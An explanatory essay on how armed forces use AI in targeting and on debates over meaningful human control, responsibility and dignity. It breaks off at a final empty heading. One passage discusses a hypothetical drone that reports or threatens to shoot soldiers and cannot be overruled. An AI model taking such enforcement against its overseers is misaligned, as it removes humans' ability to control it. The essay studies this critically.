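# Ethical Review, Leader Education and Human Control Before Armed Forces Use AI in Targeting and Decisions

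## How AI enters targeting and command decisions

Armed forces use machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, to help decide what to attack. Some of this software runs inside weapons that find their own targets. More of it runs on headquarters computers, where staff officers use it to search images, rank possible targets and compare courses of action. Before this software goes into service, governments can require lawyers to review it, senior officials to approve it, engineers to test it, and commanders and operators to learn its limits. These checks need to cover different things depending on where the software acts between the first sighting of a target and the strike, and on what people still do themselves.

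The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. The response may be kinetic, meaning physical force such as a missile, or non-kinetic, such as jamming a radar.

### One suspected launcher

Suppose an enemy is firing missiles at a port from somewhere in a wooded valley. A satellite image shows a long vehicle under the trees beside a farm, 300 metres from a village. It might be a mobile missile launcher. Under US doctrine, staff handle a possible target like this through a targeting cycle of six phases, which they can overlap or repeat.

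The commander begins by stating the aim (stop the attacks on the port), setting priorities and deciding who may approve what. Software can do little more at this stage than draft and summarise. The aim matters at every later step because, in Air Force doctrine, a target is important only to the extent that it enables enemy activity the commander needs to stop. A model that recognises launchers has no information about whether a particular launcher does this.

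Target development comes next, and this phase uses machine learning the most. A detection model scans the image and draws a box around the vehicle, with a label and a score. Fusion software compares this detection with other data, such as a radar track from the night before and a radio signal from the same wood, and merges them into one record if the times and places fit. If the data came from two different vehicles, the merged record describes a launcher that does not exist. Other software can nominate the vehicle as a target and rank it against hundreds of others. Staff must then validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law, the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may shoot) and a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

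In the capabilities phase, planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the civilian harm. Software can propose a munition based on the target's hardness and the weapon's accuracy. It can also estimate how many people the blast would reach, based on the nearby buildings and how many people are usually in them at that hour. If a farm nearby took in two displaced families last week, the estimate will miss them unless someone has updated the data. Under US doctrine, the estimate alone does not determine whether to strike, and cases where expected harm exceeds set thresholds go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Air Force added requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm when it revised its targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

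The commander then approves, changes or rejects the target list and assigns forces. By then the launcher may have driven off. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe a 72-hour planning cycle for air strikes in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Even when the cycle runs perfectly, three or four days pass between headquarters' guidance and the strike. One of the two researchers watched General Tommy Franks repeatedly grow frustrated with this delay during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A faster procedure, dynamic targeting, handles targets that turn up too late for the plan, but commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it. So the appeal of AI here is largely speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days.

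During the strike, a recognition model in the missile's nose can compare the camera view with stored patterns of a launcher and steer the missile towards a match. In the assessment phase, software can compare images from before and after the strike. A false finding that the missile missed could lead to a second one being fired, which could hit people who have come to help.

### The law that applies at each step

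Military lawyers advise throughout this process, mainly by applying three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if they learn that their information was wrong.

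Under the principle of distinction, the commander must determine whether the vehicle by the farm really is a launcher, and a recognition model can supply evidence on that. A program can also estimate that a bomb would kill four people in the farmhouse. Proportionality requires a judgment about whether four deaths are excessive for the sake of one launcher, and no score can settle that because it means weighing unlike things. As a precaution, the commander might wait until the family leaves, use a smaller warhead, or send a drone for another look, which takes time.

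None of the three rules mentions software. CNN reported in 2026 that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the "kill chain", the military's name for the sequence from finding a target to hitting it.

### Where the score comes from

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. A recognition model multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights. During training, engineers feed in images that people have labelled, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model's output differs from the label. After enough rounds, the model labels most of the training images correctly. With good data, it may also correctly label most new images of the same kind.

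The last step turns raw totals into scores. Say the model has three categories, and the vehicle by the farm gets a total of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". A common formula raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to each total and divides by the sum:

launcher = *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94

When the screen shows "launcher, 94%", the score compares "launcher" with the system's other categories. It can be read as a 94% chance that a launcher is there only if testers have checked the system's scores against known cases, and only for images like the ones in those cases.

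If the object under the trees is a mobile crane, and the training images contained no cranes, the formula still divides 100% among launcher, truck and bus. If the crane's long boom brings the totals to 3 for launcher and 1 each for truck and bus, the model labels the crane a launcher at 79%. Designers can add a "none of these" category, but the model learns that category from examples too, so it helps most with the kinds of object that someone thought to include.

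The basic weakness of trained models is that they can fail in conditions absent from their training data, and their confidence score may not drop when they do. A model trained on images of desert in summer may do badly in a snowy forest, or when the enemy uses a new pattern of camouflage net. The problem is worse in war than in most civilian uses because the enemy tries to create such conditions. The Pentagon recognised the problem early. Its 2012 weapons policy, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists possible causes of failure that include decoys, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor), unanticipated battlefield situations, human error and coding mistakes.

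An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates text. The model takes in text, and in many newer versions images too, assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can therefore answer questions that nobody planned for, such as which of forty sites aircraft should hit first, and why. But the same process produces both the ranking and the reasons, and an explanation of why a farm vehicle belongs at the top can read equally well whether or not it is based on the intelligence file. Rankings are also harder to check than labels. Testers can compare a classifier's labels with a set of correct answers, but a recommendation about forty sites may have no single correct answer, and the same request can produce a different ranking on another day.

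### In the weapon or on the staff officer's screen

The usual categories for these systems come from Directive 3000.09, the 2012 US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons. President Trump has ordered the department to update it by early September 2026, as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The definitions below come from the 2023 revision.

Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon system can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous one attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has picked. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even though it flies there alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories with the popular phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and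 "out of the loop." With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. A human on the loop can watch the weapon and stop it. A human out of the loop cannot watch or stop the weapon once it is active. The official definition, which Brookings reproduces in a glossary, also counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because it needs no further input to attack, even though an operator can override it.

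A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets, priorities or courses of action to a person who decides. It does not fire weapons itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe six functions of such a system: taking in data of all kinds, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, sharing its data with others, and connecting directly to existing military systems.

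The launcher model from the valley could be used in any of these categories. On an analyst's screen, it draws a box, and the analyst zooms in, perhaps asks for another image, and accepts or dismisses the detection. In a drone that sends back video and waits for approval, the same box serves as a request to attack. A drone with permission to attack anything that scores above 0.9 starts its dive when the detection passes that threshold. The model's weights can be identical in all three cases. The systems differ in what engineers have connected to the model's output and in the unit's orders, so nobody can tell from the model alone which category a system belongs to.

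Existing weapons differ in how much they leave to a human operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones from the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which means a human in the loop. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones whose operators picked the targets on screen, while onboard vision could keep the aircraft on course if the radio link failed. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the Russian V2U can complete the whole attack sequence by itself. A weapon can also be fully autonomous without modern AI. The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters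 since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

The definitions leave some cases unclear. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A person selected the group but not the individual tanks, and the directive does not specify how closely the tanks must stay together to count as that group.

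The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves a larger gap before the operator's approval. It requires a person to have selected the target but doesn't cover how they came to select it. Software may have found the vehicle, merged the signals, put it at the top of the list and proposed the missile, leaving one human approval between two automated stages. People disagree about how much that person has to understand and how long they need. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it largely doesn't apply to a program that only recommends targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's proposal to extend the directive to mission planning.

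### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply computer vision to the large volume of imagery from drones and other sensors. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, grew into a much broader tool, a shared digital map on which staff can view intelligence, manage targets and pass them to the units that will fire. Once a person approves, the system automatically sends the target information and the fire order to the artillery.

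Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to how the corps handled targets. Its supporters most often quote a figure from that year, when 20 people did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003.

That ratio is striking, but it measures only staffing, not how many of the targets were correct or how closely each of the 20 people could examine what they approved. It also compares two periods nearly twenty years apart, and much else about military computing changed in between. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute the change to the combination of a large shared store of data, AI tools and flexible displays, not to image recognition alone. They write that air planning staff have recently built target lists in spreadsheets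 and slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. Replacing those files would greatly reduce the number of staff needed, even without image recognition.

The system still spread quickly. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, put active users at 20,000 in 2025. By March 2026 every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, was using it. That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it an established place in the budget. He wrote in a memo that this would provide stable funding for its development, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The war with Iran had begun a few weeks earlier. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that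 US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in roughly the first week.

Militaries have since begun using language models alongside image classifiers. An unnamed official cited in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* described staff giving a generative AI system a list of possible targets and asking it to prioritize them, considering factors such as where aircraft are. People then evaluate the answer and take responsibility for acting on it. This came sooner than Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led Project Maven, expected. In Bloomberg's *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, is Just The Beginning* (2024), he predicted that it would take five years for the military to feel comfortable letting AI recommend the best weapon or the order of attack.

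AI may also start some steps in targeting that human operators now initiate. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each one. The Pentagon had already approved a new, unpublished edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a human operator initiates each action under the existing rules, while under the new edition AI would start some steps with a person supervising. A defense official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That can be true even when software begins the search and assembles the list of targets, leaving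 an officer only to approve it.

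## What meaningful human control requires

An officer who approves strikes from a list assembled by software has control in one sense, since nothing fires until the officer agrees. Since 2013, people have debated whether that is enough, using the term "meaningful human control". The term roughly means that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it, but it doesn't specify how much is enough.

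Two cases help distinguish the main accounts. In the first, a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. She has set it to spend 40 minutes searching a 10-by-10-kilometre area for one model of enemy tank, and she can neither watch it nor call it back. In the second, an officer at headquarters reviews a list of 40 possible targets that software has ranked, and approves or rejects each one before any crew gets an order. The munition is an autonomous weapon system with the human out of the loop, while the list comes from a decision-support system with the human in the loop. Most of the accounts give some reason to doubt the labels' implication that the list is much safer.

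### A phrase from a campaign

British ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from their own defence ministry was less firm. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and a legal one if the system properly assessed the rules of war. The campaign group Article 36 seized on the mismatch. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a person always sets some parameters of a machine's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, with three minimum requirements:

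- **Information:** the operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why the system suggested each object as a target, the aim of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
- **Action:** a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

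One attack may include several target objects. But Article 36 believes human control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely assessment of the target and its surroundings.

The tank hunter might meet this standard, because someone must deliberately launch it and each munition can make only one attack. Article 36 noted that people already defend certain anti-missile guns and sensor-triggered munitions by arguing that operators understand the sensor and limit where and for how long it works. How tight those limits must be is a separate question, and forty minutes over a town is very different from forty minutes over an empty plain. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes testing a weapon on time, geography and discernment, which at least identifies the settings to debate.

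The ranked list meets the requirement of action forty times. It can still fail on information, because the officer needs to know why each object is on the list, and a rank and a score do not explain that. Article 36 (2015) later told British MPs in a briefing that control has to be more than someone pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

The phrase spread quickly, partly because it left so much undefined. In 2013 the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people must keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to International Business Times UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. People often dropped the phrase's last three words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that some people now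 meant control over the weapon, others over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), and others over each attack. A commander can control a munition at launch but have no control over the attack it makes half an hour later.

### Informed decisions and tested weapons

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) drew three conditions from how people use weapons that almost nobody objects to. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained the operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

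To show what falls short of meaningful human control, they describe a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, so a human fires every shot, but without knowing at what or why.

Horowitz and Scharre also reject demands at the other extreme. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that armies have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet is plainly responsible for the shot. No past war has met the committee's standard, so it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

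Under these conditions, the tank hunter can qualify as being under meaningful human control without any link to its commander. The commander needs good reason to think that the box contains enemy tanks and few civilians, and she needs to know how the recognition model fails. Testers also need to have tried the model on vehicles that look like the target. Knowing only the model's advertised accuracy of 95% does not meet the conditions.

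The officer with the list may be checking it carefully or may be like the man who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and the screen looks the same either way. Programs that rank targets also raise a difficulty that Horowitz and Scharre did not have to address directly in 2015. They allow an operator to rely on sensors. They also allow reliance on other people's work, as a pilot relies on the staff who chose the target, because those people are responsible for their earlier choices. A ranking program falls between a sensor and the staff, because it makes a choice that staff used to make but bears no responsibility for it.

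### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw on the literature on free will. They borrow John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea that people are responsible for an act when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this idea from one mind to a whole system of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

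The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children were at the target, for example, the system would have to register them and change its behaviour as its users' reasons require. A good record does not show that it would. The paper cites an image model that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it identified wolves correctly only when they were photographed in snow.

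The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

Suppose the commander wants to destroy working tanks whose crews are still fighting, but her munition responds only to the shape of a tank. If the crew has climbed out and surrendered, or if villagers are stripping a wreck for scrap, she no longer has that reason to attack, but the munition would attack anyway, so tracking fails. She can partly fix this without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers could give self-driving cars separate lanes, so that the cars never meet the cyclists they handle badly. Similarly, the commander can send the munition only where such cases are very unlikely to arise.

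The tracing condition is harder to meet for the list. The engineers may know that the ranking is unreliable for vehicles under trees but assume that checking it is the officer's job. The officer may accept that he answers for each strike but, because his training was short, think the ranking is better than it is. Nobody then both understands the ranking's limits and accepts responsibility for the strikes. The philosophers call this split between programmers and commanders a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly answer for a harm, and adding an approval button does not close it.

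Oddly, the account accepts that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over it, because the weapon does what she wants and she is to blame. So control is necessary for acceptable use, but not sufficient.

### Control spread over the whole process

All these accounts rely to some degree on a person near the weapon. Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, argues that air forces already work differently. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she gives the example of an F-16 sent to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain.

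Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and the recommended weapons. Other people have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range of the compound but cannot see it. The aircraft's computer suggests the moment of release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis.

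Intelligence staff, lawyers, planners and the commander all exercised considerable judgment in this strike, even though the pilot, taken alone, looks uncomfortably like the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed over the targeting cycle, and that the useful question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes a similar argument using a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants. In that scenario, the public asks about the operator but overlooks the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

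On this view, the 40 minutes the tank hunter spends alone matter less than who decided that the area held only military vehicles, and on what evidence. The list is under less human control than its place "in the loop" suggests. The F-16 pilot's trust was reasonable because people had done the checking. Where software has taken over that checking, the officer's approval may be the only human judgment left in a process that used to contain a dozen. Ekelhof's description is the most realistic of the four accounts, but she does not say how many of those judgments an organisation can hand to software before it loses control. She allows that "meaningful human control" could be the name for that threshold.

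The accounts differ most on whether a person must decide close to the moment of attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that following NATO's targeting procedures before launch can be enough, while Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, requires a "near-time decision" by an operator for each attack. Asaro would therefore reject the tank hunter even on an empty plain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough for the procedures to provide it.

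### Control or judgment

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and instead requires, in Directive 3000.09, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Bain, *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, 2026). The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. Horowitz and Scharre list the directive's safeguards for this requirement, including realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, time limits on operation, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons.

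Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36, thinks the two standards amount to the same thing. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she argues that control has always meant the rules and processes by which people authorise force, delegate authority and answer for the result. It never required direct physical control of the weapon, because no archer controls an arrow after release. American doctrine has rules and processes for all three, and the Pentagon's law of war manual places legal duties on persons, not on weapons.

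She is persuasive about the overlap, but the choice of term still matters to states. Supporters of "control" like it because it sounds firmer than "judgment", and because Article 36's version attaches responsibility to each attack. Denmark told other governments that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and Croatia said a ban on weapons without it should not be unthinkable. These states thought a common demand was worth some vagueness. Roff recalls that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate a prohibition. A government that accepts it may later find that it has taken a first step toward a treaty.

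A standard of "appropriate" human judgment lets a military use one level of judgment for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles and another for a strike in a city, and it does not require an operator to approve each target. States that have or want autonomous weapons have an interest in that flexibility. The standard is weak because those same states decide what is appropriate.

People also disagree about whether the standard adds anything to the law. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see meaningful human control as a way to comply with existing rules from people who see it as a new principle, on a par with distinction and proportionality. Only a new principle would forbid a weapon that could follow every existing rule. CNAS (2015) told UN delegates that its analysis took no position on whether they should adopt the concept. Governments later agreed that humans must retain responsibility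 for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further.

For the ranked list, "judgment" is arguably a better word than "control", because the officer has complete control of the approval button but may not have formed any judgment of his own about the target. However, the directive that uses the word "judgment" largely excludes such software.

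### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for requiring a responsible human comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing does not result from a malfunction or mistaken identity. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, but they do not justify the act. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

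1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths a force causes. We owe enemies at least this much, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for them. They may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control.
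3. The commander cannot fairly answer either, because her orders influenced the machine's choice of target without determining it.
4. Nor can the machine. Responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, punishment implies suffering, and no foreseeable machine suffers in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative.
5. So nobody can, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children act independently enough that their officers do not fully control them, but they are not responsible enough to be blamed themselves.

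Sparrow's argument depends mostly on the claim about the commander. A gunner also cannot determine where every shell lands, and we hold gunners responsible because they accepted the risk when they fired. Sparrow agrees, and says existing autonomous weapons are similar enough to artillery to be treated the same way. The tank hunter surely belongs with them, since it compares shapes and adopts no aims of its own. His argument applies in full only to machines that choose in some richer sense, and he admits that how they would do so remains "somewhat mysterious". *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, contends that the argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

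Sparrow's remark about human approval matters more for current systems. He considers a pilot who fires because an AI display has marked an aircraft as hostile. He doubts that we can simply hold the pilot responsible if the display was wrong. The officer with the ranked list is in the same position for each of forty targets.

Militaries usually reply with command responsibility, the principle that whoever orders the use of a system is responsible for it. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, refine this principle. If commanders had a suitable AI system and deliberately used a different one, they are responsible for the unethical outcome. If they used the right one and it still produced an unexpected wrong, everyone should treat the event as a human decision made in good faith. This is workable, but the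 second half concedes a good deal to Sparrow, who accepts that accidents without a culprit happen in every war but objects to a weapon whose nature makes them typical.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This answers the complaint that blaming a commander is unfair, because the person volunteered. It does less for the relatives in Sparrow's first premise, who would learn who had signed, but that person could not tell them why their son died. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and signing provides none of these.

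### The objection from dignity

Many people would object to machines killing even if a general could be held accountable for every death. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) calls it profoundly disturbing that machines might make life-and-death decisions that have always belonged to humans. Asaro derives a requirement of human control from the right to dignity, and the Holy See has taken the position that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves.

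The argument's premise is that killing a person can be compatible with their dignity only if someone recognises them as a person and decides, for reasons, that they must die. A machine cannot make that decision because it recognises patterns but has no grasp of what a life is worth. A person whom a machine selects and kills therefore suffers a wrong beyond the death itself, and better accuracy cannot remove that wrong. Human Rights Watch finds a legal basis for this argument in the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

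Critics usually object that war has never met this standard. The F-16 pilot did not recognise anyone in the compound, and a shell cannot recognise anyone either. Roff adds that preferring to have a human pull the trigger can lead to worse results, such as when soldiers fire an unguided mortar that kills more bystanders than an accurate autonomous weapon would. Defenders of the standard can answer that a person at least chose the compound. They can also accept the comparison and condemn the older weapon, as Sparrow does with anti-personnel mines, which he thinks show deep disrespect because no one decides whom they kill.

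The dignity objection does not fit the tank hunter well, because the weapon selects a vehicle and the crew die as a result of being inside. The objection is much stronger against a machine that selects people by their appearance or behaviour. It also applies to a ranked list of named individuals if the officer spends only four seconds on each name, since it is hard to say the officer has recognised anyone as a person in that time.

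Article 36 makes a related argument about the law itself. No formula determines when civilian harm is excessive, so the rule against it works only because people make the moral judgment, argue over it and choose to comply when they could do otherwise. A machine does not make that choice if it is unable to break the law. If machines made most of these judgments, the law would lose part of what gives it force, however well the machines performed.

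### Blame for the nearest human

Nearly everyone agrees that the remedy is to keep a person involved. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019), a researcher at the institute Data & Society, explains how this can go wrong. She studied accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest a failure in an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, quotes this comparison in its account of her work.

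She argues that automation spreads control over designers, managers, software and operators, but law and public opinion still put most of the blame on whoever was at the controls. That person had only part of the control, and perhaps only for the last few seconds. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software flies a modern aircraft for most of a journey, but American regulations and courts hold the pilots responsible for its operation.

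Sparrow fears that nobody will answer for a death, while Elish describes how the wrong person can be blamed, an outcome that human approval makes more likely. If a bad strike comes from the ranked list, the record will show the officer's name and when he approved it. It may contain little about the engineer who never tested the system on vehicles under trees, or the commander who expected forty decisions before lunch. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that should raise doubts, adds to the officer's risk of blame by making him more likely to approve a bad strike.

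So the accountability requirement in Article 36's list depends on the information requirement. Punishing an operator who had no fair chance to notice an error lets the public blame someone, but it doesn't put anyone in control.

### Might machines obey the law better?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that robots might one day follow the laws of war more reliably than people do. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger, revenge and exhaustion, he says, but a robot has none of these and need not shoot first to save itself. If robots did prove more reliable, insisting on human control would lead to more civilian deaths. Bain reports a similar claim, that autonomous weapons could be more ethical because they remove human bias and slow reactions.

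The history behind Arkin's premise includes the My Lai massacre, which Probasco and Jang (2025) discuss in *Military AI*. In March 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in the Vietnamese village, mostly old men, women and children. More would have died if Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson had not landed his helicopter and confronted the officer in charge. Probasco and Jang ask whether a drone overhead could someday do what Thompson did. It could warn the soldiers that the villagers were unarmed, which they call coaching, or report the soldiers to headquarters. At the extreme, it could threaten to shoot the soldiers, much as Thompson told his crew to shoot if the soldiers fired on him or the villagers. The drone would then be an enforcer that the soldiers could no longer overrule.

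My Lai is a much stronger argument for machines that restrain soldiers than for machines that kill without them. A false alarm from a coaching drone delays an attack, while a false detection by a munition may kill a family. Sparrow's later *Robots and respect* reviews Arkin's exchange with critics who doubt that machines can perceive the relevant facts or reason about context well enough. In an example from Nalin and Tripodi that requires no unusual malfunction, a loitering munition ordered to destroy a radar station continues its attack even though a family drives past at the last moment.

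Arkin's claim compares machines with soldiers, so error rates for both under the same conditions could in principle settle it for a given task. A machine could well do better than soldiers at telling tank models apart but much worse at recognising surrender. Even if machines did better at both, the dignity objection would remain, but its defenders would have to say how many extra civilian deaths they would accept to have a human make the decision.

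### The cost of deciding slowly

Sparrow himself sets out the military case against human approval. Combat keeps getting faster, and some kinds will leave too little time for a person to decide. An enemy can also jam the radio link between weapon and operator. Once one country fields weapons that work without the link, other countries have a strong reason to do the same.

Armed forces accepted this argument long ago for defense against incoming missiles. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire without a person pressing a button for each target. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on, and watching them, ready to switch them off.

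The argument is weaker for a headquarters. Ten extra minutes on each of forty targets would take one officer six hours and forty minutes, or four officers an hour and forty minutes. A force has time for that in a three-day planning cycle, though not when the target is a launcher that will drive off in a quarter of an hour. Nalin and Tripodi cite a caution that moving people, equipment and munitions often takes much longer than deciding, so faster decisions may gain little. They reply that headquarters must keep updating its orders as a battle changes. That is fair, but it justifies faster updates more than approving targets unread.

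### Splitting a decision into parts

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung argue that militaries don't have to choose between fast machines and moral humans. They divide a decision into four steps: list the options, identify the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each result is worth. In their view, machines should do the first three, with occasional human help, because people are poor at handling many options and worse at probability. Only people should do the fourth, because it involves deciding how much lives are worth.

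Commanders would state those values as numbers. In one of their examples, destroying an enemy aircraft carrier adds 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet subtracts 500. Suppose software offers two attacks, with probabilities invented here for illustration. The long-range attack has a 50% chance of destroying the carrier and a 10% chance of losing the jet. The close-range attack raises those chances to 70% and 60%.

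long range: 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 450
close range: 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 500 = 400

The software recommends long range. If the commander instead values the jet at 300 points, the totals become 470 and 520, and the recommendation reverses. The pilot's life depends on a number that someone typed in, and DeWees and colleagues want that person to know it. They also want commanders to record such trade-offs and train for the task.

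Applied to the ranked list, this would be a real improvement on a bare score, because the officer could see which values produced the order and change them. But the steps do not separate as cleanly as the scheme requires, because deciding which results to list is already partly a moral decision. If the list of possible results leaves out the two displaced families in the farmhouse, no value that the commander sets will protect them. DeWees and colleagues also allow commanders to set the values in advance so that systems can act at machine speed. The commander then judges before anyone knows the facts of the attack, and no one makes Asaro's near-time decision. This may be tolerable for the tank hunter, whose commander judges in advance anyway, but proportionality in a village is much harder to settle with values set the week before.

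### Advice on going to war

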